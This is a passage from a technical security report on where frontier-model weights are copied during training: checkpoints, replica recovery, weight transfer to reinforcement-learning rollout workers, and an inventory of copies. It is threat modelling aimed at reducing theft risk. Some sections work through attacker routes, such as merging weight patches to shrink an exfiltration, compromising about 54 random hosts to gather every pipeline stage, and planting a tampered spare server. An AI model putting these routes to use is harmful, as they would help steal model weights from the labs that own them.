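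The recovery comparison favours TierCheck even more. One competing system, Gemini (unrelated to Google's model), is designed to restore runs from memory, but in these tests it recovered through shared storage after every failure. Han and colleagues wrote their own version of Gemini because the original code isn't public.

All tests ran on 16 accelerators in four hosts, and the "rack failure" consisted of restarting all four hosts. Han and colleagues argue that larger clusters will be easier because each accelerator will have less to save. That is plausible for the saving, but the watermark depends on the slowest host, and a cluster with thousands of hosts will nearly always contain a slow one.

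The paper also describes the recovery as exact in some places and as subject to small rounding differences in others. Since the differentials leave out most entries of the large gradients, the restored state is an approximation. In the test of whether this harms the model, the final loss was slightly better than without failures. However, that model had only 124 million parameters. The failures also came 3,000 steps apart, with a base every 100 steps, so the approximation affected at most about 3 percent of the training.

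### Why old checkpoints pile up

To recover from an ordinary crash, a run needs only its latest complete checkpoint and perhaps an older one in case of damage, but teams keep many more. Besides silent data corruption, a common reason is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's error that can ruin a run. *DataStates-LLM* says the most viable remedy is to return to an earlier state and adjust the training, and cites Google's PaLM as one of the models that had such spikes. Researchers also compare old checkpoints to study how a model's abilities develop or, according to Gossman and colleagues, to see what a particular batch of data changed.

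Keeping every checkpoint is also the easiest option. In the example code by Pasqualin and colleagues, each checkpoint goes into a new directory named after its step, and nothing deletes the earlier ones. Orbax has a setting that controls which checkpoints to preserve, but someone has to choose the policy. In a test by Sun and colleagues, training an eight-billion-parameter model for a single pass over a medical dataset left 1.8 TB of checkpoints, equivalent to 16 full training states.

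For a model with a trillion parameters, keeping one full checkpoint a day over a 60-day run takes 840 TB. Most of these checkpoints will never be used to restart the run. Keeping only the 16-bit weights of each would reduce the total to 120 TB, though theft would be just as damaging. Late checkpoints are the most sensitive because they are close to the finished model, while an early one still needs much of the expensive training.

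Labs often move old checkpoints to a cheaper archive, which may be in another building or with a cloud provider. The archive has its own administrators and software, and the lab has to trust both for as long as the files exist. An attacker can reach a buffer in host memory only while the job runs, but could steal an archived checkpoint through a flaw found a year later. A lab could considerably shorten the list of people and software it has to trust by giving each stored checkpoint an expiry date and a named person who has to justify any extension.

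### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting a file normally removes its name and marks its space as free, but the contents stay on the disk until other data overwrites them. Solid-state drives write new data to fresh cells and erase the old ones later, so even overwriting a file may leave the original in place for a while. Freed memory can also keep its contents, because Linux usually clears a page only when it gives that page to another program.

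Storage systems may also keep deleted files deliberately. Many take regular snapshots so that users can undo mistakes, and cloud storage with versioning hides a deleted object but keeps its earlier version. A deleted checkpoint can therefore survive intact for weeks, and anyone with administrator rights can easily read it. This is a bigger risk than leftover disk blocks, which on a large storage system are scattered across many drives and hard to reassemble remotely. The fix is mostly administrative. Checkpoint directories need their own snapshot and versioning rules, and the clean-up program has to cover uploads that were never committed.

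Leftover blocks become a problem when hardware leaves the building. The run in *FlashNext-RL* loses its local checkpoint when someone replaces the host, but the drive still contains the data. Reflection's repair system restarts faulty hosts and, if that doesn't help, may hand them over to the vendor. Working drives can usually erase themselves on command, but a broken one may not respond. It then has to be destroyed, unless the lab encrypted the data before it reached the drive.

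## Can a run recover from failures without writing checkpoints to storage?

A run can recover from most failures without writing checkpoints to storage. A run with several replicas has identical copies of its weights in accelerator memory, and a failure rarely destroys them all. The machine that replaces a failed one can copy its part of the weights from a healthy replica, and that copy is newer than any checkpoint in storage. Restoring the full training state this way also requires each replica to have a complete copy of the optimizer's data. A run that uses ZeRO to divide that data among all its replicas has only one copy, so it has to keep a backup somewhere.

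### Meta's fault-tolerant training

The system that Salpekar and colleagues built at Meta shuts down and repairs one replica at a time. In its largest test, 98,000 GPUs across four buildings formed 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each. Each replica stays within one building because its GPUs exchange data constantly, while the replicas combine their gradients only once per step.

When a GPU fails, it stops responding during the gradient exchange. The other replicas wait 60 seconds, three times the length of a normal step, and then continue without the failed GPU's replica. Standard GPU communication software can't drop a replica this way, so Meta's engineers wrote their own program for the exchange between replicas. In it, the hosts' processors control which replicas take part, and the GPUs only move the data.

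A failure can happen partway through the exchange, when some GPUs already have the combined gradients and others don't. In each surviving replica, a lead GPU therefore checks whether the others finished. If they all did, the replica updates its weights and goes on to the next step. Otherwise it discards the gradients and repeats the step.

The failed replica gets a replacement machine and restarts all its GPUs, which then hold random numbers instead of the model's weights. It needs the current state from a healthy replica, but the healthy replicas keep training, so a simple copy would be out of date by the time it arrived.

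Meta's solution makes use of the way replicas combine gradients. Suppose the 11 healthy replicas are about to train step 100. Their weights stay as they were at the end of step 99 until the update that ends step 100, which gives the returning replica about 20 seconds to copy them. It does no training during that step and contributes a gradient of zero to the exchange:

g = g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₁ + 0

All 12 replicas then apply the same update to the same weights, and they start step 101 in the same state.

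A healthy GPU writes its state to its host's memory, and the matching GPU in the returning replica downloads it over HTTP. This keeps the traffic off the fast network that the GPUs need for training. A model with two trillion parameters has a training state of 28 TB, but each of the 8,192 GPUs downloads only its own shard of about 3.4 GB. Salpekar and colleagues write that the transfer very rarely takes longer than a training step. The returning replica also needs its position in the training data, which no other replica has. The system records this position for all GPUs at every step in a small file that contains no weights.

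### The test with 98,000 GPUs

The main result is that a failure stops training for three minutes instead of ten, which raises the effective training time from 44 to 80 percent. This assumes one failure every 18 minutes and ten minutes to repair a replica. In each 18-minute period, the run trains with all replicas for 8 minutes, with 11 of the 12 for 7 minutes, and stands still for 3:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

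The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, but its result is correct for 11/12.

The stalls in the test itself were longer. After the engineers killed a replica, the others took about three minutes to resume training, and they stalled for another 100 seconds when it returned. With a total stall of 4 minutes 40 seconds, the same formula gives 72 percent. Salpekar and colleagues traced 90 seconds of the stall to a bug and to a system that smooths sudden changes in power consumption. They found fixes for both, which should cut the total to about three minutes, but hadn't yet been able to repeat the test. The 80 percent is therefore a projection from a single short experiment.

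However, the 44 percent for the old method includes time spent repeating lost work. *PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts that repeated work at nearly 17 minutes per failure when a checkpoint is saved every 100 steps, which is almost as long as the time between failures.

Dropping a replica also leaves some steps with less training data, which could harm the model. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 256 GPUs, with models that use three billion parameters at a time. In the harshest test, they removed three replicas at once for 4,000 steps. The loss fluctuated more during the outages but ended up where it would have been without them. This is unproven for models hundreds of times larger, but labs routinely rely on such small experiments because nobody can afford to repeat a full-scale run.

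### Amazon's "checkpointless" training

Amazon sells a similar system as part of HyperPod, its cloud service for training clusters. AWS's *Checkpointless training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* reports that the company trained its latest Nova models with it on tens of thousands of accelerators. The published recovery times come from smaller clusters:

| Cluster | Model | Conventional recovery | "Checkpointless" recovery |
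|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 GPUs | Internal Amazon model | 15–30 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 256 GPUs | Llama 3 70B, pretraining | 4 min 52 s | 47 s |
| 16 GPUs | Llama 3 70B, fine-tuning | 5 min 10 s | 50 s |

These are a vendor's figures for its own product. They also combine the effects of several improvements, including a faster way to set up connections and a cache for training data, so the table doesn't show how much time the run saves by not reading a checkpoint. The evidence for exact recovery is better. In a test with Llama 3 70B on 256 GPUs, the training loss matched that of a conventional run bit for bit at every step.

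Customers must configure their training software to keep at least two complete copies of the optimizer's data. According to AWS's *In-process recovery and checkpointless training*, each extra copy uses about as much accelerator memory as a stored checkpoint uses on disk. If a failure happens during the forward or backward pass, the run returns to the start of the step. If it happens during the update, the healthy replicas finish the update, then send their state to the replacement over the same fast network that carries the training traffic.

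The name "checkpointless" is misleading, because the software still saves the complete training state in memory, either on the GPU or on the host, and falls back on a checkpoint in storage when it can't recover from memory. It is unclear how often a job has to restart completely. An AWS document reserves full restarts for catastrophes such as several machines failing at once, but also lists them as the remedy for any permanent GPU failure.

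### Backups in memory

Runs without a complete spare replica can keep backups in the memory of other hosts. *Gemini* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method for large models. In its example, a model took 42 minutes to save to remote storage. Even with back-to-back saves, a failure wasted 105 minutes on average: 42 for the latest save, which was still incomplete, 21 for half the interval between saves, and 42 to read the previous checkpoint back. Gemini saved to host memory after every step without slowing training and recovered more than 13 times faster than earlier methods.

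The chance of losing both copies of a shard depends on which hosts store them. Suppose 1,000 hosts form pairs, and each host stores its partner's shards as well as its own. If two random hosts fail at once, the run loses data only if they are partners, a 1 in 999 chance. If each host backs up to the next one in a ring, the chance is 2 in 999, because every host has two neighbours. Real failures are less random than this, and partners in the same rack can fail together.

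Google has relied on copies in memory since at least 2023. *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, explains that periodic checkpoints to storage would have been too slow for a run of that size. Recovering from an intact replica helped raise the share of time spent on useful training from 85 to 97 percent. By the time of *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a run could automatically continue with fewer chips after a failure. This cut the time lost from ten minutes or more to tens of seconds, and the run kept about 97 percent of its speed while the failed group of chips recovered.

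The Gemini 2.5 figures are stronger evidence than Meta's because they cover an entire production run, with hardware failures several times an hour. The chips spent 93.4 percent of the time computing. About half of the remaining time went to these automatic adjustments, and the other half to the rare cases in which they failed.

Some newer systems reduce what a run has to copy. Xie and colleagues designed PHOENIX for runs in which every replica has the weights but ZeRO has divided the optimizer state among the replicas. At every step, PHOENIX sends only the optimizer shards to a neighbouring host while training continues. In tests on up to 512 GPUs, a spare host took over from a failed one in about 40 seconds.

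*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) avoids the transfer when the training program crashes but the hardware still works. It cites a study of 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7 percent of failures. A separate program owns the memory that contains the weights, so they stay in place after a crash and a standby process can pick them up. Recovering this way was 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpoint-based method on up to 72 GPUs.

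Leto also handles faults that make parts of GPU memory unreadable. It reconstructs the missing pieces from parity data, which is extra data computed from the original. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, 16 pages of parity protect 1,024 pages of memory. Someone who stole only the parity would get at most 1.6 percent of the information in the training state, whereas a full backup in a neighbour's memory exposes everything it protects. But this amount of parity can't restore a lost host's data, so Leto still needs a conventional checkpoint for such failures.

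### Rebuilding lost layers without a backup

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, tested whether a run could do without a backup of most of its layers. Their method, CheckFree, is meant for runs on cheap rented machines, where a cloud provider may reclaim every copy of one pipeline stage at the same time. CheckFree fills the gap with a weighted average of the stages before and after it:

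W(i) = (a · W(i−1) + b · W(i+1)) / (a + b)

Here W(i) stands for the weights of the lost stage, and a and b are the squared sizes of the two neighbours' latest gradients, so the neighbour that is still changing more counts for more in the average. The average is a usable starting point because adjacent layers in a language model do partly similar work, and further training corrects some of the error.

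The first and last stages have only one neighbour each, so a variant called CheckFree+ trains each of them and its neighbour to do each other's work. It does this by swapping the order of the first two stages, and of the last two, for half of the training data. It still needs a small backup, which holds copies of the layers that convert text into numbers and back.

The result is a worse model for the same number of steps. Blagoev and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters while each stage had a 16 percent chance of failing in any given hour. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. On web text, it was 16.07 without failures, 17.59 with CheckFree and 17.07 with CheckFree+. Neither version can recover two consecutive stages lost at the same time.

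In a smaller test with fewer failures, CheckFree+ reached the target loss in 355 hours, compared with 558 hours for ordinary checkpointing. However, those checkpoints were saved only about every three hours, so each failure lost a lot of work. A frontier lab has little reason to use CheckFree. With 12 replicas, the lab can restore a failed stage exactly from any surviving copy, so it would need CheckFree only if the same stage failed in all 12 at once.

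### What still needs persistent storage

All these methods need some of the run's machines to keep running. If a power cut or software fault stops them all, the state in memory is lost, so Meta still writes a checkpoint to storage every 100 steps. Spreading replicas over several buildings reduces the risk of losing every copy at once. Meta's test had an average of three replicas per building, so losing one building would typically leave nine copies. Backups within a single rack or site lack this protection, so Han and colleagues keep a third copy of each base checkpoint in shared storage.

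Replicas also don't protect against silent data corruption. If a faulty chip produces a wrong gradient, the gradient exchange sends it to every replica. They all apply the same bad update, which soon reaches the backups in memory. Copying from a replica with damaged weights can also spread an error. AWS offers a checksum test to catch this, but it is off by default.

Detecting hardware corruption quickly reduces the need for old checkpoints. Google's system immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares the results from each chip. During the Gemini 2.5 run, it repeated about 0.25 percent of steps. Of those, 6 percent involved real hardware corruption, or roughly one in 6,700 of all steps. The system usually identified a faulty chip within minutes, which could take many hours in earlier runs.

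Engineers also go back to earlier states on purpose. According to Google, about 4.5 percent of the steps computed for Gemini 2.5 were replays or rollbacks for debugging the model. Replicas contain only the current state, so they can't provide an earlier one. Wang and colleagues likewise kept using persistent storage for checkpoints meant for debugging and for training other models.

A lab also has to put the training state somewhere if it pauses a run and gives the accelerators to another job, and it needs at least one durable copy of the finished model. Storing a file for evaluation is convenient but not necessary, because the training hosts could send the 16-bit weights directly to the memory of the machines that test them.

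These needs require far fewer checkpoints than Meta's 43 a day. If the whole run has to restart once every ten days and saves a checkpoint every six hours, each restart loses three hours of work on average, which adds up to 1.25 percent of the run.

### Fewer reads from storage, but a new way to copy the weights

Recovering from replicas helps prevent theft mainly because the training hosts no longer need to read stored checkpoints. Storing fewer checkpoints does little by itself. If a run restarts from storage after every failure, its hosts need permission to read the latest checkpoint at any hour without human approval. With a failure every 18 minutes, they would read it 80 times a day. A run that recovers from replicas needs a stored checkpoint only in rare emergencies, so the lab can let the hosts write to storage but not read from it, and require two people to approve each exception.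 Someone who breaks into a training host then can't download the old checkpoints. A lab that used Amazon's system this way would have to disable the system's automatic fallback to storage.

The drawback is that the training hosts now run a service that sends the training state to other machines. In Meta's test, one replica covered about 1,000 hosts, assuming eight GPUs in each, so an attacker who wanted the whole model would normally have to break into many of them. But if the service answers any request from inside the cluster, an attacker who takes over one host can request the other hosts' shards. Salpekar and colleagues mention neither authentication nor encryption for these transfers, though a paper about speed may have left them out.

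The service also makes theft harder to notice. It can move a complete 28 TB training state in about 20 seconds, and does so about 80 times a day in normal operation. An alarm for unusually large transfers inside the cluster would have to distinguish genuine recoveries from false ones. The theft would still be visible at the cluster's outside connection, which is usually much slower.

Replacement machines are another risk. The system sends them model shards automatically, so an attacker who gets a tampered server into the pool of spares receives part of the model without breaking into anything. Spares often come back from repair, where outsiders may have handled them.

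A lab can limit these risks by making the service very simple. It could send a host only the shards for that host's position in the run, over an encrypted connection, and only after the healthy replicas have confirmed a failure. One compromised host would then get about a thousandth of the model. Such a service could be much smaller than a general web server or shared file system software. But the program that assigns positions would need strong protection, because an attacker who controlled it could request one position after another.

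Amazon's version adds more software to the trusted code base. Customers run their training in a container (a packaged set of programs) that Amazon supplies, and a Kubernetes component with a view of the whole cluster directs each recovery. Meta's hosts run the new transfer service and still send regular checkpoints to storage, so its trusted code base has grown too. Recovery from replicas reduces the risk of theft only if the lab also removes the hosts' permission to read from storage and restricts who can use the new service.

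## How does reinforcement learning spread the weights to more machines?

Reinforcement learning improves a pretrained model by trial and error. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program. An automatic test or a second model scores these attempts, called rollouts, and the optimizer adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. Generating rollouts can take more than 90 percent of the training time, according to *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a system that ByteDance uses in production.

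Labs therefore often give this work to separate machines, called rollout workers, which run the model with an inference engine (software designed for fast text generation). Rollout workers don't need gradients or optimizer data, but together they need all the weights. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two coding models, reports two to three rollout accelerators for every training accelerator.

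The weights on these workers have to be recent. Each optimizer step estimates how a small change to the current model would affect its success, and attempts by an older version distort that estimate. Engineers can correct for a lag of a few steps, but a worker that kept its original weights would soon produce poor training data. Poolside sent new weights to all its workers after every second optimizer step. It also excluded attempts more than ten steps old from training, though none got that old. Ye and colleagues write that large runs send terabytes of weights to thousands of GPUs at intervals ranging from a few minutes to tens of minutes.

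A lab can avoid the extra machines by having the same accelerators alternate between training and generation. The weights then stay on the training hosts, but the lab must also trust the inference engine running there. It also can't add cheaper or more distant machines for generation, the slowest part of the work.

Rollout workers are more exposed than training hosts. In a coding task, the model runs commands in an isolated environment and receives the results. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes clusters that each manage hundreds of thousands of such environments, on a platform built to run untrusted code. The environments don't need the weights, but a flaw in the software that links them to the rollout workers could let code that the model wrote, or that someone planted in a training task, reach the weights.

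### One update, from trainer to rollout worker

*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The training hosts gather their shards into complete matrices, convert these to the format the inference engine expects, and then broadcast them to the rollout workers. Conversion may include rounding the weights to eight bits. Poolside tried this and saw no instability, but kept 16-bit weights for its released models because it couldn't tell how the small mismatch would affect a run of many days.

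Training and inference need different layouts for the weights. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) explains that training usually spreads a model over more accelerators because it also has to store gradients and optimizer data. The inference engine may also merge, reorder or transpose the same matrices to suit its calculations.

Finally, the rollout worker loads the new weights over the old ones. It can't generate text with a mixture of two versions, so it pauses and clears the intermediate results it cached with the old version. Overwriting the weights leaves no old copy, but if a version that the run still needs is about to be lost, ByteDance's system copies it to host memory.

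The difference in layout also makes the weights easier to steal from the rollout side. In the largest WeightBridge test, with the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2, the training side spread a single copy of most of the weights over 32 hosts. The rollout side used another 32 hosts to hold eight copies, each spread over four hosts. To assemble the model from stored weights, an attacker would have to break into all 32 training hosts but only four rollout hosts. Smaller models can fit on a single host. The 16-bit weights of Poolside's larger model take up 452 GB, less than half the memory of a server with eight H200 accelerators, the type Poolside used for pretraining.

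A standard broadcast exposes even more because it sends every worker the whole model, even if the worker keeps only an eighth of each matrix, according to vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used inference engine. An attacker who controls one worker can therefore collect the complete model during a single update.

### Which programs see the weights

Poolside sends weights straight from the training accelerators to the rollout accelerators, without passing through host memory or object storage. It uses RDMA, which lets a network card read and write memory without the operating system handling the data. The programs on the data path are the training program, the communication library, the drivers and the inference engine. The host's operating system still has to be trusted, because it controls the hardware and could read the same memory.

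WeightBridge is a library that connects different training frameworks and inference engines. To find out which weights each accelerator needs, it numbers every weight in the model and runs each side's normal loading code on the numbers instead of the weights. The numbers that end up in each accelerator's memory show which weights belong there. The library compares the results and plans a transfer in three stages. First, the training hosts together send each weight once. The rollout hosts then exchange the pieces they still lack, and finally the accelerators inside each host share the weights over their internal links. Each rollout host receives only the weights it needs, which removes the exposure that a broadcast creates.

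The library can also hold weights in host memory on either side, so that computation continues during the transfer. In a test with a 30-billion-parameter model on a fast network, the average accelerator stood idle for 0.14 seconds per update with direct transfer and 0.61 seconds with host-memory copies on both sides. Direct transfer is both safer and faster on such a network, though Jiang, Hsia and colleagues expect host-memory copies to help over slower links.

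In Meta's internal framework, each rollout host used to assemble the full model in its own memory before its accelerators loaded their parts. Replacing this process with WeightBridge made weight updates 6 to 11 times faster and removed the need for a complete copy on every host. WeightBridge can't yet handle different number formats for training and rollout, so a lab that generates text with 8-bit weights but trains in another format would need something else.

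Other systems keep more copies of the weights to update faster. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) reports cutting an update of Kimi K2 from 53 to 7.2 seconds, but this requires an additional 32 GB of weights in host memory for every training process. In ByteDance's system, rollout workers fetch the weights from one another's accelerators. A central server keeps a list of which workers have which version but never handles the weights, so it belongs to the control plane. It still needs strong protection, because newly started machines rely on it to find where to read the model.

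| Route | Software that handles readable weights | Copies outside accelerator memory |
|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer (Poolside) | Training program, communication library, drivers, inference engine | None |
| Transfer library (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues) | The same kinds of software, plus the transfer library | None, or host memory on one or both sides |
| Transfer between workers (Ye and colleagues) | A client library in every worker, plus drivers and inference engine | Host memory, only to save a version from being lost |
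| Object storage (*Composer 2 Technical Report*) | Upload program, cloud storage service, download program, inference engine | A cached copy at the trainers and files in storage |

### Updates through storage and between regions

Sending weights through storage adds the most software to the data path, but the training and rollout machines then don't need a direct connection. Cursor used this route for Composer 2, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters. After every training step, the training processes uploaded the changes in the weights to a shared bucket in Amazon's S3 service. Fireworks AI ran the rollouts on clusters in the US and Europe, which downloaded the changes and rebuilt the current model. So the software and staff of at least two outside companies, Amazon and Fireworks AI, could affect the security of the weights. Hugging Face has since built a similar route into its open-source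 training library, as it describes in *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026).

Sending full weights this way would be too slow for frequent updates. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated in *NeMo-DCR* that a trillion-parameter checkpoint takes 87.5 minutes to move between Amazon regions through object storage. Their system sends only the changes, which took two and a half to five minutes in tests where 3 to 5 percent of the weights changed. The real updates they measured changed a smaller share of the weights.

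How the rollout side applies the changes also affects where copies of the weights end up. The software in verl's *Delta Weight Sync* overwrites the changed weights in accelerator memory and never assembles a full second copy on the rollout side. For separate clusters or datacenters, vLLM's *Delta Weight Sync* describes a method that patches a checkpoint on the rollout host's disk and then reloads it. This leaves a complete model in persistent storage at the rollout site, with all the problems of deleting it.

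### Why most 16-bit weights stay the same

Small updates are possible because most changes to the 32-bit master copy disappear when the optimizer rounds it to 16 bits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains why this is so common in reinforcement learning. Large changes make training unstable, so labs use a low learning rate, typically around 0.000003, and Adam moves a weight by roughly that amount per step. Neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. A weight that starts exactly on one of these values has to move half that distance, which takes about 10 steps in the same direction, before its rounded value changes. Larger weights generally take longer.

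Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 percent of the 16-bit weights stayed the same in an average step, in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues measured models with 8 to 671 billion parameters and always found at least 98 percent unchanged. The changes are scattered, so a system can't simply skip whole matrices. In a 30-billion-parameter model, about 94 percent of the weight matrices contained at least one changed value. The 32-bit master copy changes almost everywhere, so this method can't shrink checkpoints of the full training state.

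PULSE, a system built by Miahi and Belilovsky, compares each new 16-bit version of the weights with the previous one and sends the positions and new values of those that changed. The receiver overwrites its own values with these, which gives it exactly the trainer's weights. In a live test with 7-billion-parameter models, the training machines sent these patches over the public internet, through a relay network, to rollout workers around the world. The average patch was 108 MB, about 130 times smaller than the full 14 GB model.

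SparseRL-Sync works in much the same way and targets larger models. If a fraction ρ of the weights changes, and each changed weight takes two bytes for its value and four for its position, the saving is:

full size / patch size = 2 / (6ρ) = 1 / (3ρ)

When 0.62 percent of the weights change, storing only those weights and their positions makes the update 54 times smaller than the full set of weights. Across the four model sizes, the reduction ranges from 32 to 54 times. Storing the distance between changed positions instead of each full position, and compressing the values, should raise it to between 60 and 101 times. The figure of 101 is calculated, but the PULSE test suggests it is realistic.

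Hu and colleagues timed uncompressed patches for a 106-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs. With the fast network switched off, the patches cut the update time from 45.6 seconds to 2.3. For the 671-billion-parameter model, they projected but did not test a drop from nearly five minutes to about ten seconds.

Finding which weights changed can require a second copy of the model. NeMo-DCR keeps the previous version in the training hosts' memory, where it takes slightly more space than the 16-bit weights. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) avoids storing a copy by reconstructing the old values when it needs them, though Jiang, Li and colleagues measured it as about seven times slower than their own system. SparseRL-Sync saves the old values just before each optimizer step overwrites them and deletes them after the comparison, so it doesn't need a permanent extra copy.

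Sending only the changed values saves much less data when a lab trains only an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and leaves the main model unchanged. In a test in *Train High, Ship Low* (2026), about 61 percent of an adapter's values changed with each update, and sending only those values saved just 16 percent. But the whole adapter was only 139.5 MB, small enough to send in full over almost any link.

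### Narrow links, and thieves with old copies

Small updates let a lab use a much slower link between its training site and its rollout sites. Sending 2 TB of weights every ten minutes takes 27 gigabits per second. At the compression ratio Hu and colleagues calculate, a patch for the same model is about 20 GB and needs 0.27 gigabits per second. A thief using that link's full capacity would need more than 16 hours to copy the whole model, and would delay the run's own updates while doing so. Each rollout site needs one full copy first, but after that, restarted workers can get theirs from a neighbour at the same site, as NeMo-DCR allows.

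This protects only the training site. The rollout site has the complete 16-bit model, so it needs equally strong limits on its outside connections.

A patch contains only about 1 percent of the weights, so it is of little use to a thief on its own. But a thief who already has the previous version of a trillion-parameter model can update it by stealing a 20 GB patch instead of the full 2 TB. Updating an older copy takes more data, but the amount grows slowly. In the models that Miahi and Belilovsky tested, versions eight steps apart still had more than 98 percent of their weights in common.

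Copying a hundred patches of 20 GB would move as much data as copying the full 2 TB model. An attacker inside the network could move less by merging the patches there, keeping only the latest value for each changed weight, and sending out the result once. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work in which coarse comparisons found that an entire reinforcement learning run had changed only 5 to 30 percent of a model's weights. For a model with a trillion parameters, the new values would take up 100 to 600 GB, and a map with one bit per weight to mark their positions would add 125 GB. Someone who stole the model before reinforcement learning could therefore get a close copy of the finished one by moving 225 to 725 GB. If a lab had set a limit on outgoing data to slow a 2 TB theft, it would delay this thief only about a ninth to a third as long.

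If a lab applied reinforcement learning directly to a public model, anyone who obtained the patches in the storage bucket could reconstruct the trained model, because the original weights are already public. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, but trained it further before reinforcement learning began. The public version lacks those earlier changes, so the patches alone would not be enough to reconstruct Composer 2.

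## How many copies of the weights exist at once, and how many are necessary?

A large run can easily have a hundred complete copies of the model at once, although it could train with one copy and a backup. A copy here means a complete set of the weights from one training step, precise enough to run the model. A training state contains the model twice, as 16-bit weights and as master weights, but it counts as one copy because someone who can read the 16-bit weights can usually read the master weights too.

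Labs copy the weights for four purposes. Working copies are those the accelerators train. Recovery copies, in host memory, peer memory or local disks, let a run resume quickly after a failure. Retained copies are the checkpoints in shared storage and archives. Derived copies serve other jobs, such as generating rollouts, testing the model or trying out a compressed version.

Some copies are whole and in one place, such as a model file in shared storage. Others are split into shards across hundreds of hosts, and an intruder has to collect a full set. Many storage systems also duplicate every block on three different drives so that no data is lost if one fails. Programs still access these duplicates as one file, so they count as one logical copy and give a remote thief nothing extra. They matter when drives leave the building, because duplication puts pieces of the model on more drives. A snapshot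 or older version of a file counts as a separate logical copy because an administrator can open it.

### An inventory for one trillion parameters

Suppose a lab is at the end of a 60-day pretraining run for a trillion-parameter model, with 15 replicas, the middle of the 10 to 20 that Salpekar and colleagues report. Each replica has 800 hosts with eight accelerators each, for a total of 12,000 hosts and 96,000 accelerators. Each replica divides the model's layers into 16 pipeline stages of 50 hosts. The hosts in a stage split its training state among themselves and gather each layer's weights just before using them.

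One replica saves a checkpoint every 33 minutes. The lab keeps the latest two on the hosts' local drives and in shared storage, moves one a day to an archive, and exports a 16-bit model file once a week. Meanwhile, a small reinforcement learning job, the size of the WeightBridge test described earlier, trains a recent checkpoint on 32 hosts and generates text on 32 more. Two evaluation jobs are running, and someone has made a four-bit version to test on a single server. The hosts encrypt nothing, so every copy is readable by anyone who controls the machines or has an account with access to the files.

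| Copies | Number | Size of each | How long each lasts | Needed for a full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working: training replicas | 15 | 14 TB | The whole run | 16 hosts |
| Working: reinforcement learning trainer | 1 | 14 TB | The length of the job | Up to 32 hosts |
| Recovery: buffers in host memory | 1 | 14 TB | 33 minutes | 800 hosts |
| Recovery: local drives | 2 | 14 TB | About an hour | 800 hosts |
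| Retained: latest checkpoints in shared storage | 2 | 14 TB | About an hour | 1 account |
| Retained: daily checkpoints in the archive | 60 | 14 TB | Months or years | 1 account |
| Derived: exported model files | 8 | 2 TB | Until someone deletes them | 1 account |
| Derived: rollout workers | 8 | 2 TB | Until the next update | 4 hosts |
| Derived: evaluation machines | 2 | 2 TB | Hours | 4 hosts |
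| Derived: four-bit version | 1 | 0.5 TB | Until someone deletes it | 1 host |

That makes 100 logical copies and about 1,170 TB. If the storage system and the archive store three copies of every block, their 884 TB take up about 2,650 TB of drive space.

Each training host stores only 1/800 of the model, but all 125 GB of its stage's 16-bit weights pass through it in every step. An intruder who can watch one host in each of the 16 stages for a single step therefore gets the whole model.

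That number is the same for one replica as for fifteen. Additional replicas only give the intruder more machines to choose from, 750 for each stage instead of 50. Even an intruder who breaks into hosts at random, with no idea which stage each belongs to, needs surprisingly few. The average number needed to find all 16 stages is:

16 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16) ≈ 54

This is less than half a percent of the cluster, and again the number of replicas makes almost no difference.

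The archive contains more than half of all the copies, and one account with read access is enough to take any of them. The weekly exports are similar, and a thief would find them more convenient because they need no conversion.

An inventory like this can also miss unrecorded copies. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected labs to confine them to datacenters. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, about 40 people from across the industry who want to make SL5 protection available to US labs. A two-terabyte model is inconvenient to carry, but the four-bit version would fit on an ordinary laptop.

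### What a run can't do without

Training needs one working copy of the weights, because every step changes them. It also needs a recovery source, meaning enough data to restore whatever a failure destroys. That source must be outside the failure domain, the set of machines that a single fault can disable together.

How far away a spare copy has to be depends on the fault it must survive. Parity stored on the same host, as in the Leto system by Kim and colleagues, is lost if the host fails, and TierCheck's copy on a neighbouring host is lost if the rack fails. Meta spreads its replicas over several buildings, so some survive either failure. Han and colleagues list Meta's system as needing a fetch from remote storage, with extremely high overhead, after a rack failure. That doesn't fit Meta's description, because losing a rack would normally stop only one replica.

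The largest failure domain is the whole cluster, and if it fails, only persistent storage outside it survives. A run therefore needs at least one sharded working copy and one stored checkpoint, plus a second checkpoint briefly while it replaces the old one. In principle, the run could also recover from every smaller failure using the stored checkpoint. All other recovery copies exist because restarting from storage is slow.

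Speed is also the reason for 14 of the 15 replicas, because a single replica of 800 hosts would need about 900 days for the same training. A lab could instead spread one copy over all 12,000 hosts, but the hosts would have to exchange layers between buildings throughout every step. In Meta's network, messages between buildings take 30 times as long to arrive as messages within a rack.

Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas as a compromise. With many small replicas, each failure disables less of the cluster, but every replica must hold the full training state, and small ones run short of accelerator memory. Salpekar and colleagues free accelerator memory by moving optimizer data to host memory, from which an accelerator can fetch a gigabyte in about 60 milliseconds. If that data includes the master copy of the weights, as it normally does, every replica constantly holds the model in host memory,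 where software without access to the accelerators may be able to read it.

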